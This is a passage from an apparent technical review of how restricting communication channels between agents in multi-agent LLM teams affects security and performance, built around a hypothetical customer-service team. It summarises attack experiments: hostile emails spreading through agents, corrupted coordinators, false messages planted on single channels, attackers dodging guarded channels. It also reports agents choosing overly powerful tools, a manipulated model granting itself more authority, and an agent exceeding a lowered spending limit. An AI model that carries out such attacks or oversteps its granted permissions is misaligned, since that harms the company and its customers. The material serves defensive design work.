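The customer-service team has a more basic difficulty. Its agents do different jobs, so Payments can't compare Planner's answer about a refund with one from Writer. The company could have three agents assess each refund separately and let ordinary code release the money only if two agree. Payments would then depend on three incoming channels instead of one, but the assessors would need no channels to one another. This would protect against one faulty assessor, but much less against a hostile email that all three read, especially if they run on the same model.

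### Is one coordinator easier to guard?

In a star, a bad coordinator can do more harm than bad workers. When Chataigner and colleagues corrupted the coordinator's first answer, about 27% of the workers' decisions and 22% of the coordinator's own final decisions changed. Corrupting up to three of the four workers had almost no effect on the final decision, and corrupting all four changed it in about 13.5% of cases. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, false claims infected every agent when they started at the hub of a star but few when they started at a worker. The team also stops if the coordinator crashes.

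The usual reply is that one agent is easier to guard than six. The company can give the coordinator its best model, limit what the coordinator reads and have an employee review its decisions. Doing the same for every agent in a mesh would cost far more.

A simple model can show when this reply works. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) treats each agent's belief as a mixture of its starting view, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours. Once the beliefs settle, the equations reduce to

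b = (1 − k)s + km,

where b is the agent's final belief, s is its starting view, m is the average belief of its neighbours, and k is how far it gives way to them. Let 0 stand for the truth and 1 for an attacker's false claim. Suppose that a team has six agents, that the honest ones start at 0 with k = 2/3, and that the hostile one always stays at 1.

| Hostile agent | Average final belief of the five honest agents |
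|---|---|
| The coordinator of a star | 0.67 |
| One worker in a star | 0.15 |
| Any agent in a mesh | 0.29 |

The star has both the worst and the best case in the table. If each of the six agents is equally likely to be the hostile one, the star averages 0.24, slightly better than the mesh's 0.29. The star remains better as long as the chance that the hostile agent is the coordinator is below about 26%. Changing k moves this threshold, but never below one in six. In this model, the star therefore keeps its advantage if the coordinator is guarded well enough to be no more vulnerable than the average worker.

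The coordinator may be difficult to guard, because it normally reads reports from all the workers and so is exposed to more hostile text than any of them. Fixed-format messages from Reader and Records make Planner easier to guard. The model also compares average beliefs, while a company may care more about the worst case if one false belief can lead to an emptied account.

Coordinators have a mixed record of refusing harmful requests. A GPT-4o coordinator with one executor refused 94% of Hagag and colleagues' harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, while a single agent refused 75%. In the code setting, the same arrangement refused only 53%, compared with 84% for a single agent. A company can't assume that a coordinator will refuse harmful requests just because it is well placed to see them.

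The company can also require a second signature on refunds and have Payments enforce its own limits. In any topology, both measures reduce what an attacker gains by taking over Planner, the coordinator.

### Which topology has the best support?

The best choice depends on the threat, and the evidence is stronger for some threats than for others.

| Threat | Best-supported topology | Strength of evidence |
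|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | No overall winner. With GPT-4o, the mesh did best in the browser, and the star was the best team for code and desktop tasks | Moderate that topology matters for older models, but weak for any general ranking. The choice of model often matters more |
| Hostile text entering at one agent | Any topology with no route from that agent to those that can do damage | Strong for removing the route, if the software enforces the list and no undeclared path remains. Weak for ranking topologies that keep a route |
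| One bad member, when all agents answer the same question | A mesh or something close to it, with independent first answers | Moderate, from small teams facing brief or easily spotted faults |
| A bad coordinator | A mesh instead of a star | Moderate. Several experiments agree that the hub has far more influence than a worker |
| A bad member in a team that divides up the work | No clear winner | Weak. Arif and colleagues simulated the routing, and the other tests of bad members gave every agent the same question |

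## What does restriction cost a team in performance and flexibility?

The second list had an obvious drawback, because it ended refunds by email. Other drawbacks of restricting channels are harder to notice. A fact may never reach the agent that needs it, or it may arrive late or altered after other agents relay it. The coordinator may get more messages than it can handle. The team may also face a task that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

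### The messages a refund needs

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, and the company wants Planner to approve every refund. Under open communication, the refund can take three messages. Reader sends the request to Records, which adds the price and forwards both to Planner, and Planner tells Payments to pay.

Under the first list, Reader and Records can write only to Planner. A refund takes four messages: Reader reports the request, Planner asks Records for the price, Records answers, and Planner instructs Payments. Under the second list, Reader can't tell Planner about the email. If an employee starts the refund instead, Planner needs two messages to get the price and a third to instruct Payments.

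The table assumes that every reply needs its own channel.

| | Open communication | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages for a refund requested by email | 3 | 4 | Impossible |
| How many of those Planner sends or receives | 2 | 4 | None |
| Messages for Payments to tell Planner that a refund failed | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Messages for Writer to get a missing fact from Records | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
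| Steps from Reader to Writer | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One extra message per refund is a minor drawback, and the impossible entries matter more. If the customer's card has expired, Payments cannot report the failure, and Writer may already have promised the money. Once the company lets Payments record refunds in the customer database, Planner can ask Records whether the payment went through, but that takes two messages instead of one, and Planner has to think to ask.

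### How teams compare across tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every set-up had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more computation.

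Workers in the independent teams never exchanged messages, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams were arranged as a star, decentralized teams as a mesh, and hybrid teams as a star with some extra links between workers. The table shows, for three of these structures, the relative change in success rate compared with a single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Star | Mesh |
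|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Cutting all communication between workers gave the worst results in each of these five settings. Some of that loss may come from the crude final step, which didn't include a vote. In the sixth setting, command-line tasks, the independent teams did slightly better than a single agent, while the star-shaped teams did 19% worse.

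The star and the mesh were much closer to each other, with success rates in the table differing by at most five percentage points. Adding links between a star's workers did not raise its success rate. Averaged over all six settings, these hybrid teams succeeded 45.2% of the time and plain stars 46.3%, even though the hybrids took 44 turns per task instead of 28. This suggests that a team with a coordinator loses little when its workers can't talk to one another. But the main comparison used teams of at most four agents, in which a star has at most six fewer channels than a mesh, so a larger team might lose more.

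Whether the task could be divided mattered more than the choice between star and mesh. In financial analysis, agents can study company filings, news and operations separately, whereas in Minecraft each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. In a star, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages used up computing budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

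Kim and colleagues also report an error amplification factor, which uses the text agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not count wrong answers. The factor was set at 1.0 for a single agent, and was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for meshes, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for stars. However, independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents (63% versus 53.4% of the time), and the factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measures. A coordinator that checks its workers' results probably catches some errors, but the factor exaggerates the benefit.

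### Facts that never arrive

Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the facts the whole group knows favour the wrong option and only facts held by individual members reveal the right one. Human groups handle these decisions badly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows, according to research cited in *Consilience* (2026).

AI teams have a similar weakness. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decisions from real contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the minimal set of facts each decision required. They then compared one model that had every fact with a team in which each agent had one fact and a coordinator questioned the agents in turn. Across eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find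 their facts in the source documents.

The coordinator could question every agent, so missing channels didn't cause these losses. Dividing information therefore lowers a team's performance even before anyone restricts its channels. If a channel list then cuts off the only agent with a necessary fact, the team can do no better than guess.

Tight limits on message length can have a similar effect. On 53 legal problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6% when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. The company's two-field message is much shorter than any of these limits, which is fine for an ordinary refund but not for a case that needs explaining.

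Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, show which tasks depend most on wide communication. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of two to 100 agents, and let every agent communicate with every other. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| What the task requires | Topology that suits it | Single agent with all the data | Team of five |
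|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate results, such as finding the largest number | Star | 93.3% | 65% |
| Passing results to neighbours, such as keeping a running total | Chain | 70% | 47% |
| Rearranging all the data, such as sorting it | Mesh | 73.3% | 22% |

A star-shaped channel list would keep every channel the first kind of task needs, but it would force all the data for a sorting task through one agent. Teams sometimes failed even with every channel open. In 37.2% of the runs the researchers examined for causes of failure, agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28. In 28.6% of those runs, agents had all the data and still got the answer wrong.

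### Delay and distortion

Under the first list, Writer learns about a customer's complaint only through Planner. If Reader and Planner each keep a detail with probability 0.9 when they retell the complaint, it reaches Writer with probability 0.81. The second list lets Reader write to Writer directly, which raises the probability to 0.9. A channel list can therefore shorten some routes while lengthening others.

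*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses in 851 records of multi-agent runs and found that the common types of failure differed by topology. In layered teams, where work only moves forward, agents tended to withhold information or ignore what they had received, so facts from early stages didn't reach later ones. Later agents also had no way to ask for them, just as Writer can't ask Records. The association between topology and type of failure also appeared, at least qualitatively, in 408 further runs that used the same software for every topology.

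Wider access didn't solve the problem. In one run where the agents shared a pool of messages, a reviewer asked for checks on interrupted file transfers. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squared numbers, and those tests were accepted in the next review.

Relaying information through a coordinator does not always lose more of it than direct contact does. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents left out something the team had already established. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in meshes, where agents talk directly to each other, and 8.3% in stars, where they communicate through a coordinator. The rate was perhaps lowest in stars because the coordinator brought the findings together.

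Relaying also takes time, since each relay needs at least one more call to a model. But a team with fewer channels isn't necessarily slower, because it may exchange fewer messages overall. In the scaling study, stars took about 28 turns and meshes about 26, while a single agent took seven.

### When the coordinator can't keep up

Under the first list, Planner sends or receives all four messages in a refund, compared with two under open communication. Its context window also fills up faster if it keeps the details of several cases at once.

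The agents in *Silo-Bench* sometimes made one agent the leader without being told to. This worked well for finding the largest number, but on tasks such as sorting it lowered the team's success because the leader received more data than it could process. Giving all the data to a single agent instead of a team also worked poorly at larger scales. GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 80% of these harder tasks with the data meant for two agents, but only 10% with the data meant for 100.

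A coordinator can also miss information by asking questions that are too narrow. On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues compared a team whose coordinator questioned the agents with a team whose agents took turns. The turn-taking team did better by 17.8 percentage points when each agent held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent held all the facts but one. In the second case, 99.2% of the agents with necessary facts did speak, but the coordinator's questions drew out only part of what they knew. When the researchers replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute," the coordinator's additional disadvantage in the second case disappeared.

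Planner could make the same mistake by asking Records only what order 81 cost. Records would give the price but might not mention that the customer had already been refunded. A broader question would help, but it would also put more customer data in Planner's prompt, which the privacy rules are meant to prevent. Adding earlier refunds to the fixed fields that Records may send would be a reasonable compromise.

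Giving the coordinator a better model may not solve the problem. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that star-shaped teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with a strong coordinator and weak workers.

### Tasks nobody foresaw

Suppose a customer emails to say a battery caught fire. Under the eight-channel list, with its two-field message, Reader can tell Planner only the order number and "other". Writer receives the whole email but can write only to Mailer. The customer gets a sympathetic reply, and Planner never learns about the fire.

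Under open communication, Reader could have warned every agent, but a hostile email could have spread through the same channels. The company can instead send every "other" case to an employee. This keeps strangers' text away from Planner, but the restriction then requires an employee's time to handle these cases and further work to update the list when they become common.

Restricting a team to one communication pattern can hurt its performance because the best pattern varies by task. Park and colleagues compared two patterns on legal problems. In one, each speaker chose the next; in the other, all the agents answered at once. Choosing the next speaker did 3.9 percentage points better when one of the facts was shared with the whole team, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra agent that had none of the necessary facts. The better pattern depended on which agents knew which facts,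 and a designer often can't predict that for a general-purpose assistant.

None of these experiments gave a team with a fixed channel list a task that the list's designer had not foreseen, so the claim that such lists reduce flexibility depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

### The multi-agent security tax

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making agents more suspicious also makes them worse at collaborating. In the simulations, an attacker took over one agent and used it to spread malicious instructions through the team. The researchers tried two kinds of defence: a general safety instruction, and "vaccination", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious instructions safely. Both kinds reduced the spread of the instructions and the number that agents carried out, but tended to make the agents collaborate less well.

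This is only indirect evidence about channel lists, because the defences changed how agents responded to messages without removing any channels. A suspicious agent may refuse a reasonable request from any other agent, whereas a channel list will probably hinder mainly the work that needs a missing channel.

A loss of performance also doesn't prove that a team has become safer, so a company has to measure the two separately. Hagag and colleagues found no correlation between security and performance across their designs. Their browser mesh at first completed fewer legitimate tasks than the star, but it caught up once its agents shared a memory.

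### When fewer channels cost little or help

Researchers began removing channels mainly to save money. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate in a large mesh takes many messages. In 2024, Li, Du and colleagues compared sparser arrangements in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*. According to Gou and Liu's summary in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), debate with fewer links could match or beat a mesh at lower cost.

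AgentPrune, also from 2024, learns which links help with a task and deletes the rest. In one test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it reduced the text agents had to read but slightly lowered accuracy. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that AgentPrune's layouts did no better than random ones with a moderate number of links, so the choice of links may have mattered less than their number.

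Shen and colleagues also tested why a moderate number of links might work best. They started with six fully connected GPT-3.5 agents and removed links until only a chain remained. Accuracy was highest between these two extremes. On 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer, and its influence on the result was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full network. On 500 questions that the team had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer, and its influence was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain.

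A November 2026 survey, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* by Liu, Chen and colleagues, concludes from this experiment that sparse routes weaken both harmful and useful information. It cautions that the experimenters selected the questions separately for each topology, so the topologies were not compared on the same test. It also notes that the experimenters supplied the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have found them through discussion.

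A designer who knows where hostile text enters can still do better than removing channels at random. For example, closing the Reader→Payments channel cuts Payments off from a dangerous source and loses little, because Payments should get its instructions from Planner anyway.

DySCo, a more recent system by Gou and Liu, changes the links during a discussion by scoring every possible link in each round. The score rises with the sender's past reliability, stated confidence, disagreement with the recipient and relevance to the task, and falls with the cost of the message. Each agent then receives messages only through its two highest-scoring links. The table gives results for teams of six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents on 300 questions of each type.

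| Method | Mathematics | Logic | Common sense | Tokens per mathematics question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.3% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 400 | 3.2 s |
| Six separate answers and a vote | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 | 4.5 s |
| Mesh | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 | 18.6 s |
| Fixed ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 | 9.4 s |
| DySCo | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 | 9.8 s |

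The ring's results best indicate how a fixed channel list would perform. The ring scored 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points lower than the mesh, but used about 70% fewer tokens and took half the time. DySCo also had fewer links than the mesh and scored about two points higher, but this gain came partly from giving more weight to trusted agents. Without that feature, its mathematics score fell to 81.5%, slightly below the mesh.

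DySCo is not a security measure. Any agent may hear from any other in some round, so over a whole discussion an attacker can have the same reach as under open communication. A hostile agent can also raise its score by claiming to be confident. A company could still use such a system if it limited the software's choices to channels the company had already approved.

The strongest evidence that fewer channels can help comes from Park and colleagues' test on 44 tax problems, in which some agents held the necessary facts and others held none. When the agents without facts received source documents to discuss, the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. Removing those agents' messages before the final decision raised the success rate to 68.9%. The test doesn't show whether the messages were misleading, distracting or simply too long.

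A team may also need fewer channels between workers when a strong model makes the final decision. In *TeamGym*, teams did better with Qwen3 models deciding if agents could read earlier messages before speaking, but with GPT-5.5 deciding, teams whose agents all answered separately did best. The deciding agent still has to hear from every agent that holds a necessary fact.

### Which tasks lose the most?

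Restricting communication probably hurts most on tasks that need facts from several agents, especially if nobody can predict which agents will have them. A short list of allowed channels also works poorly when every agent may need data from every other. Unusual cases suffer too, unless the team can pass them to a person. Tasks that divide into separate parts lose much less, provided every worker can report to a coordinator with enough capacity. When each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft tasks, a single agent may do better than any team.

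The evidence that removing channels barely reduces performance comes mainly from question-answering benchmarks. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Gou and Liu, every agent saw the whole question, so an agent with fewer channels missed only other agents' responses. In the customer-service team, an agent without a channel to Records may be unable to get the price of an order, which only Records can look up. The question-answering experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

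*TeamGym* and *Silo-Bench* are closer to the company's situation because they divide the necessary information among agents, and the scaling study had agents use tools over many steps. But these are also benchmarks, and none of the studies measured a working deployment before and after it restricted its channels.

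## Who decides which channels exist, and how is the list kept current?

A designer can list the customer-service team's channels in advance, but can't do this for a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks arrive one at a time in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this leaves the policy to the user, who may know nothing about security. They suggest that administrators could write rules for a whole organization, or that software could infer a policy from the user's request. A language model might also act as a policy assistant and ask the user about anything unclear in the request.

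The policy may also have to change mid-conversation, when the user moves on to a new task. The software can clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to set the new permissions while untrusted text is already in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem open.

Even for a known task, the necessary permissions depend on how the agents do it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two ways to prepare a report. An agent can process approved records locally, or it can send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, but the task doesn't need that plan. They therefore look for a plan

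π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set already granted. In the customer-service team, a refund plan in which Planner reads the email needs a free-text channel from Reader. A plan in which Planner gets only an order number and a type of request needs much less. A designer who copied the channels from the first workflow would never discover this.

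### Adding channels one at a time

Starting with an empty list of channels is safer. The designer first writes down what each agent must know, then marks which agents read text from outsiders and which can do damage.

| Agent | What it must know | Outsiders' text it reads | Damage it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Which email to open | Emails | Misreport a request |
| Planner | Order number, type of request, price, status | None | Order a false refund |
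| Records | Which order to look up | Fields that customers filled in | Reveal customer data |
| Writer | What the customer wrote, order status, delivery date | Emails passed on by Reader | Write a false or revealing reply |
| Mailer | The finished reply | Anything quoted in the reply | Send data out of the company |
| Payments | Order number and amount | None | Pay out money |

The designer then adds a channel for each item in the second column, using the narrowest format that will work, and recomputes reach after each addition. Reader and Records already see the customer's own wording, and the last column below shows which other agents could receive it.

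| Channel added | Format | Reachable pairs | Other agents that customers' wording can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner→Reader | Email number | 1 | None |
| Reader→Writer | Free text | 3 | Writer |
| Writer→Mailer | Free text | 6 | Writer, Mailer |
| Planner→Records | Order number | 7 | Writer, Mailer |
| Records→Planner | Price, date, status | 11 | Writer, Mailer |
| Planner→Writer | Status, delivery date | 11 | Writer, Mailer |
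| Planner→Payments | Order number, amount | 13 | Writer, Mailer |
| Reader→Planner | Order number, one of four requests | 16 | Writer, Mailer |

A large increase in either of the last two columns is a reason to look for a narrower format. Records→Planner adds four reachable pairs, and if it carried free text, it would also put customers' stored comments in Planner's prompt. Shared files and databases need the same check, since each one adds channels.

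Next, the designer runs a batch of past emails through the team to see what breaks. Three problems might turn up:

- A refund fails because the customer's card has expired, and Payments can't tell Planner. The designer adds Payments→Planner, limited to "paid" or "failed". This raises the number of reachable pairs to 21 but carries no customer's wording anywhere new.
- A customer wants to change an address. Reader can report the request, but its two fields have no room for the new address. Writer can send the customer a link to the account page instead, which needs no new channel.
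- A customer reports a battery fire, which goes to an employee like every other case marked "other".

Only the failed refund justifies a new channel, although opening one might have seemed the obvious fix each time.

### Finding the channels that matter most

Some of the nine remaining channels are more dangerous than others, and checking every message on all of them takes time and blocks some legitimate messages. Li and colleagues' system, MESA, ranks a team's channels by how much harm false information on each could do. It needs the channel graph and some ordinary runs of the team, but no record of past attacks.

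Six of its measurements come from the graph alone:

- **Betweenness** is the share of shortest routes between agents that use the channel, added up over all pairs.
- **Information bottleneck** is 1 if no other route joins the channel's two ends. Otherwise it is 1 − 1/L, where L is the number of steps in the shortest detour.
- **Bridge** is 1 if there is no other route and 0 if there is.
- **Endpoint centrality** is the number of channels at the busier of the two ends, divided by the number of other agents in the team.
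- **Sender's out-degree** is the number of channels leaving the sender, divided in the same way.
- **Recipient's in-degree** is the number of channels entering the recipient, divided in the same way.

A channel's score rises with the first three values. It falls with the others because well-connected agents have more chances to compare what they hear.

The measurements can rank channels differently. On the nine-channel list, Planner→Writer is on the shortest route for six of the 21 reachable pairs, and Planner→Payments for only three. But Planner→Payments is a bridge, so it scores 1 on both the bridge and bottleneck measures. Planner→Writer scores 0 on the bridge measure and 0.5 on the bottleneck measure because there is a two-step detour through Reader. The graph measurements don't account for message formats, so they count this detour even though it couldn't carry a delivery date, since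 Planner can send Reader only an email number.

Two tests on the running team provide information missing from the graph. The first checks whether the work depends on a channel by removing it and measuring how far the team's accuracy falls. The second checks whether the work depends on what the messages contain by keeping the channel but replacing its messages with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information.

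MESA then converts each measurement into a rank between 0 and 1 among the team's channels, with tied channels sharing their average rank. The bridge measure stays at 0 or 1. It reverses the three measurements that lower risk and averages all eight with equal weight:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8.

Li and colleagues also tried learning the weights from attack results, but the learned weights gave slightly worse rankings on new topologies. They dropped three other candidate measurements, including distance from the final decision, because each was unreliable or added too little.

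### How well the ranking works

The researchers tested MESA's ranking on a customer-service team much like this one, with five agents handling 20 refund, exchange and warranty cases. They rewrote the messages on one channel at a time to contain plausible but false information, and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct outcome into a wrong one. The 20% of channels that proved most dangerous accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The 20% that MESA predicted would be most dangerous accounted for 42.9%, compared with 22.0% for a random choice.

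The researchers then guarded some channels with a detector that checks each message's claims against the recipient's other evidence and replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder.

| Channels guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as guarding them all, though about two thirds of attacks still succeeded either way. These figures come from two small models in five topologies, and the margins of error for MESA and random placement overlap, so the size of MESA's advantage is uncertain.

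MESA's advantage also depends on agents holding different information. In a software team whose members all saw the same specification, its top 20% of channels covered only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than a random choice. An attacker who knows which channels are guarded can use others. In sparse teams with two guarded channels, such an attacker succeeded 58.3% of the time. Choosing the two at random from the top four before each run lowered the success rate to 47.8%.

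The removal test raises a channel's score when the team works worse without it, so many of the most dangerous channels are also necessary. A high rank is therefore not enough reason to cut a channel. Planner→Payments is probably one of these necessary channels, so the company should keep it and rely on Payments' refund limits to guard it. A channel that makes no difference when removed or blanked is a better candidate for cutting, provided the tests included unusual cases.

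The score also leaves out how easily an attacker can reach a channel, so the company has to judge that separately. Among the channels an outsider could plausibly influence, those from the database agent were more dangerous than those from the customer-facing agent, because other agents treated database reports as facts. The company might therefore guard Records→Planner before Reader→Planner. It should recompute the ranking whenever it changes an agent, model or channel.

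### Fixed lists and permissions that pile up

The simplest way to maintain the list of allowed channels is to keep it fixed until a person approves a change. This suits a team with stable duties, and anyone can inspect the list. But people add channels when something breaks and seldom remove them, because an unused channel causes no visible problems.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measures of excess permissions outside agent communication. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. In another study, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. The incentives are the same for channels between agents, though nobody seems to have made a similar count of them.

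*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in financial services, which it calls authority creep. A company introduces an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes its confirmation rules. Without anyone deciding that it should, the agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system under the oversight designed for the pilot.

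Adding a single channel can matter a great deal. Suppose Planner never learns when a reply bounces, so an employee adds a channel for Mailer to tell it. This tenth channel raises the number of reachable pairs from 21 to 30, the same as under open communication. If Mailer forwards the whole bounce notice, which may quote the customer's email, the customer's wording reaches Planner. Limiting the channel to an order number and the word "bounced" would prevent that.

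One named person should therefore own the list and recompute which agents can reach which others before approving any change. Each entry needs a reason, a format and a review date. Without a single owner, as Joshi and colleagues note, product staff may own the model, engineers the infrastructure and compliance staff the policy, and nobody can reconstruct who authorized an action. Their prototype records a fingerprint of the rules in force with every decision about a tool call or a message between agents, so an investigator can tell which version of the list let a message through.

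### Learning the list from logs

The company could instead allow every channel for a month, record which ones the agents use, and keep only those. Researchers derived access rules from logs long before language models existed. According to *VEPA* (2026), a central concern in that work is that sparse evidence produces overly permissive rules.

A log can also omit a channel that the team needs only for product recalls, since it may go unused in an ordinary month. Conversely, a channel that agents used out of habit or under an attacker's influence would enter the list as normal work. The system is also unprotected during the month of open communication.

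Logs are more useful for shortening a list. Software can flag any channel idle for 90 days and prompt its owner to check whether the reason for it still holds. Before removing the channel, the company can replay past cases without it, including rare ones. *VEPA* uses a similar safeguard for new rules proposed by a model, which must pass fixed checks and a replay of earlier cases before they are adopted.

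### Lists that a model drafts for each task

A model can draft a new list for every task, so old permissions don't pile up. *ClawGuard* (2026) includes a prompt for this, though it covers websites, files and commands instead of channels. The prompt instructs the model to allow only what the task requires and to send doubtful commands to the user. The model receives only the system's instructions and the user's request, so a hostile web page can't influence the draft. *Sapien* (2026) also derives its rules from the user's request, with no human writing or checking them.

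A model may draft a bad policy. *Environment Steering* (2026) acknowledges that its model-written policies may be too strict, too loose or missing, and its researchers checked them by hand. Models also don't reliably choose the smallest permission a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

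*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a manipulated prompt can get a model that writes the policy governing it to grant itself more power. *ActGov* (2026) reduces this risk by letting a model propose rules only before deployment. It then uses harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and past attacks and a formal check to find gaps.

For a team, the draft also has to distinguish between agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority. For example, a task policy that allows refunds doesn't specify that only Planner may request one.

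The customer-service team's tasks arrive in strangers' emails, so a model that drafted the list from an email would be taking instructions from a possible attacker. A better option is to use templates that people approve in advance, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests for common tasks. The software could choose a template using the request field in Reader's message. The "delivery status" template would leave Planner→Payments closed, while the "refund" template would open it. A hijacked Reader could still put "refund" in that field, but it couldn't create a new combination of channels.

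### Channels that expire

The Planner→Payments channel is temporary if it opens only for refunds. The software could close it after one message or ten minutes, much as SAGA's tokens expire.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a general scheme of this kind for agents' permissions. An agent normally holds a small baseline and can borrow more, for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

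s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination that it already has. In their example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and the software refuses the third outright.

A session keeps these marks after a permission expires, because what the agent read is still in its context. Likewise, closing the Reader→Writer channel does not remove a hostile email from Writer's prompt, so the software should also clear Writer's context between cases. Applied strictly to the whole team, though, the rule might forbid email replies, as Bell and LaPadula's rule would. The scheme is also untested, and nobody knows whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

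If Planner's refund request times out, letting the channel expire blocks another attempt but does not cancel the first, which Payments may have completed. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may retry in a different form, for example by splitting the refund in two, so a check for identical requests would miss the repetition. The company's software, not Planner, should give each refund a number that stays the same across attempts and treat the refund as possibly paid until Payments confirms the outcome.

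Temporary channels also create more approval requests if a person has to open them. Parkinson and colleagues report one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. But in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Zhou and Zhang would reuse an approval for later steps within its original limits, so that people only have to consider requests that exceed them.

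### Connections to other organizations

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, prepared that report for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and published it on August 10, 2026. It sets out possible controls without prescribing any, because the right choice depends on the harm a system could do. Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connect agents deliberately across business functions, so most of the advice is for systems that are still uncommon.

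They distinguish agents under one organization's control, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. A company can easily misjudge which group its agents belong to. The customer-service team looks internal, but a customer's own AI agent may have written the email that Reader opens.

One of the report's options for organizations that share rules is to restrict agents to monitored channels on an approved list. The shared platform can enforce a message format, and the organizations should agree on what its terms mean, since each may interpret a field called "deadline" or "authorised" differently. The platform can also tag data with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff, so investigators can trace an attack across companies.

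An outside agent may also try to move the conversation elsewhere by supplying a web address or proposing another protocol. Reid and colleagues advise treating these as content, not as instructions to connect. An agent should be able to connect only to services on its approved list. Otherwise, one permitted channel can lead to others that nobody approved.

Suppose the company lets a courier's agent send delivery updates to Records. A fixed format with a tracking number, date and status would be enough. The company can't see which other agents write to the courier's agent, so it can't compute reach on the courier's side. It should assume that any of those agents could influence the updates, and never let an update trigger a refund without a further check.

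Permissions can also go out of date during a long exchange. In one example from the report, a company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and must use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest having the agent seek confirmation before it commits and adding a cooling-off period afterwards.

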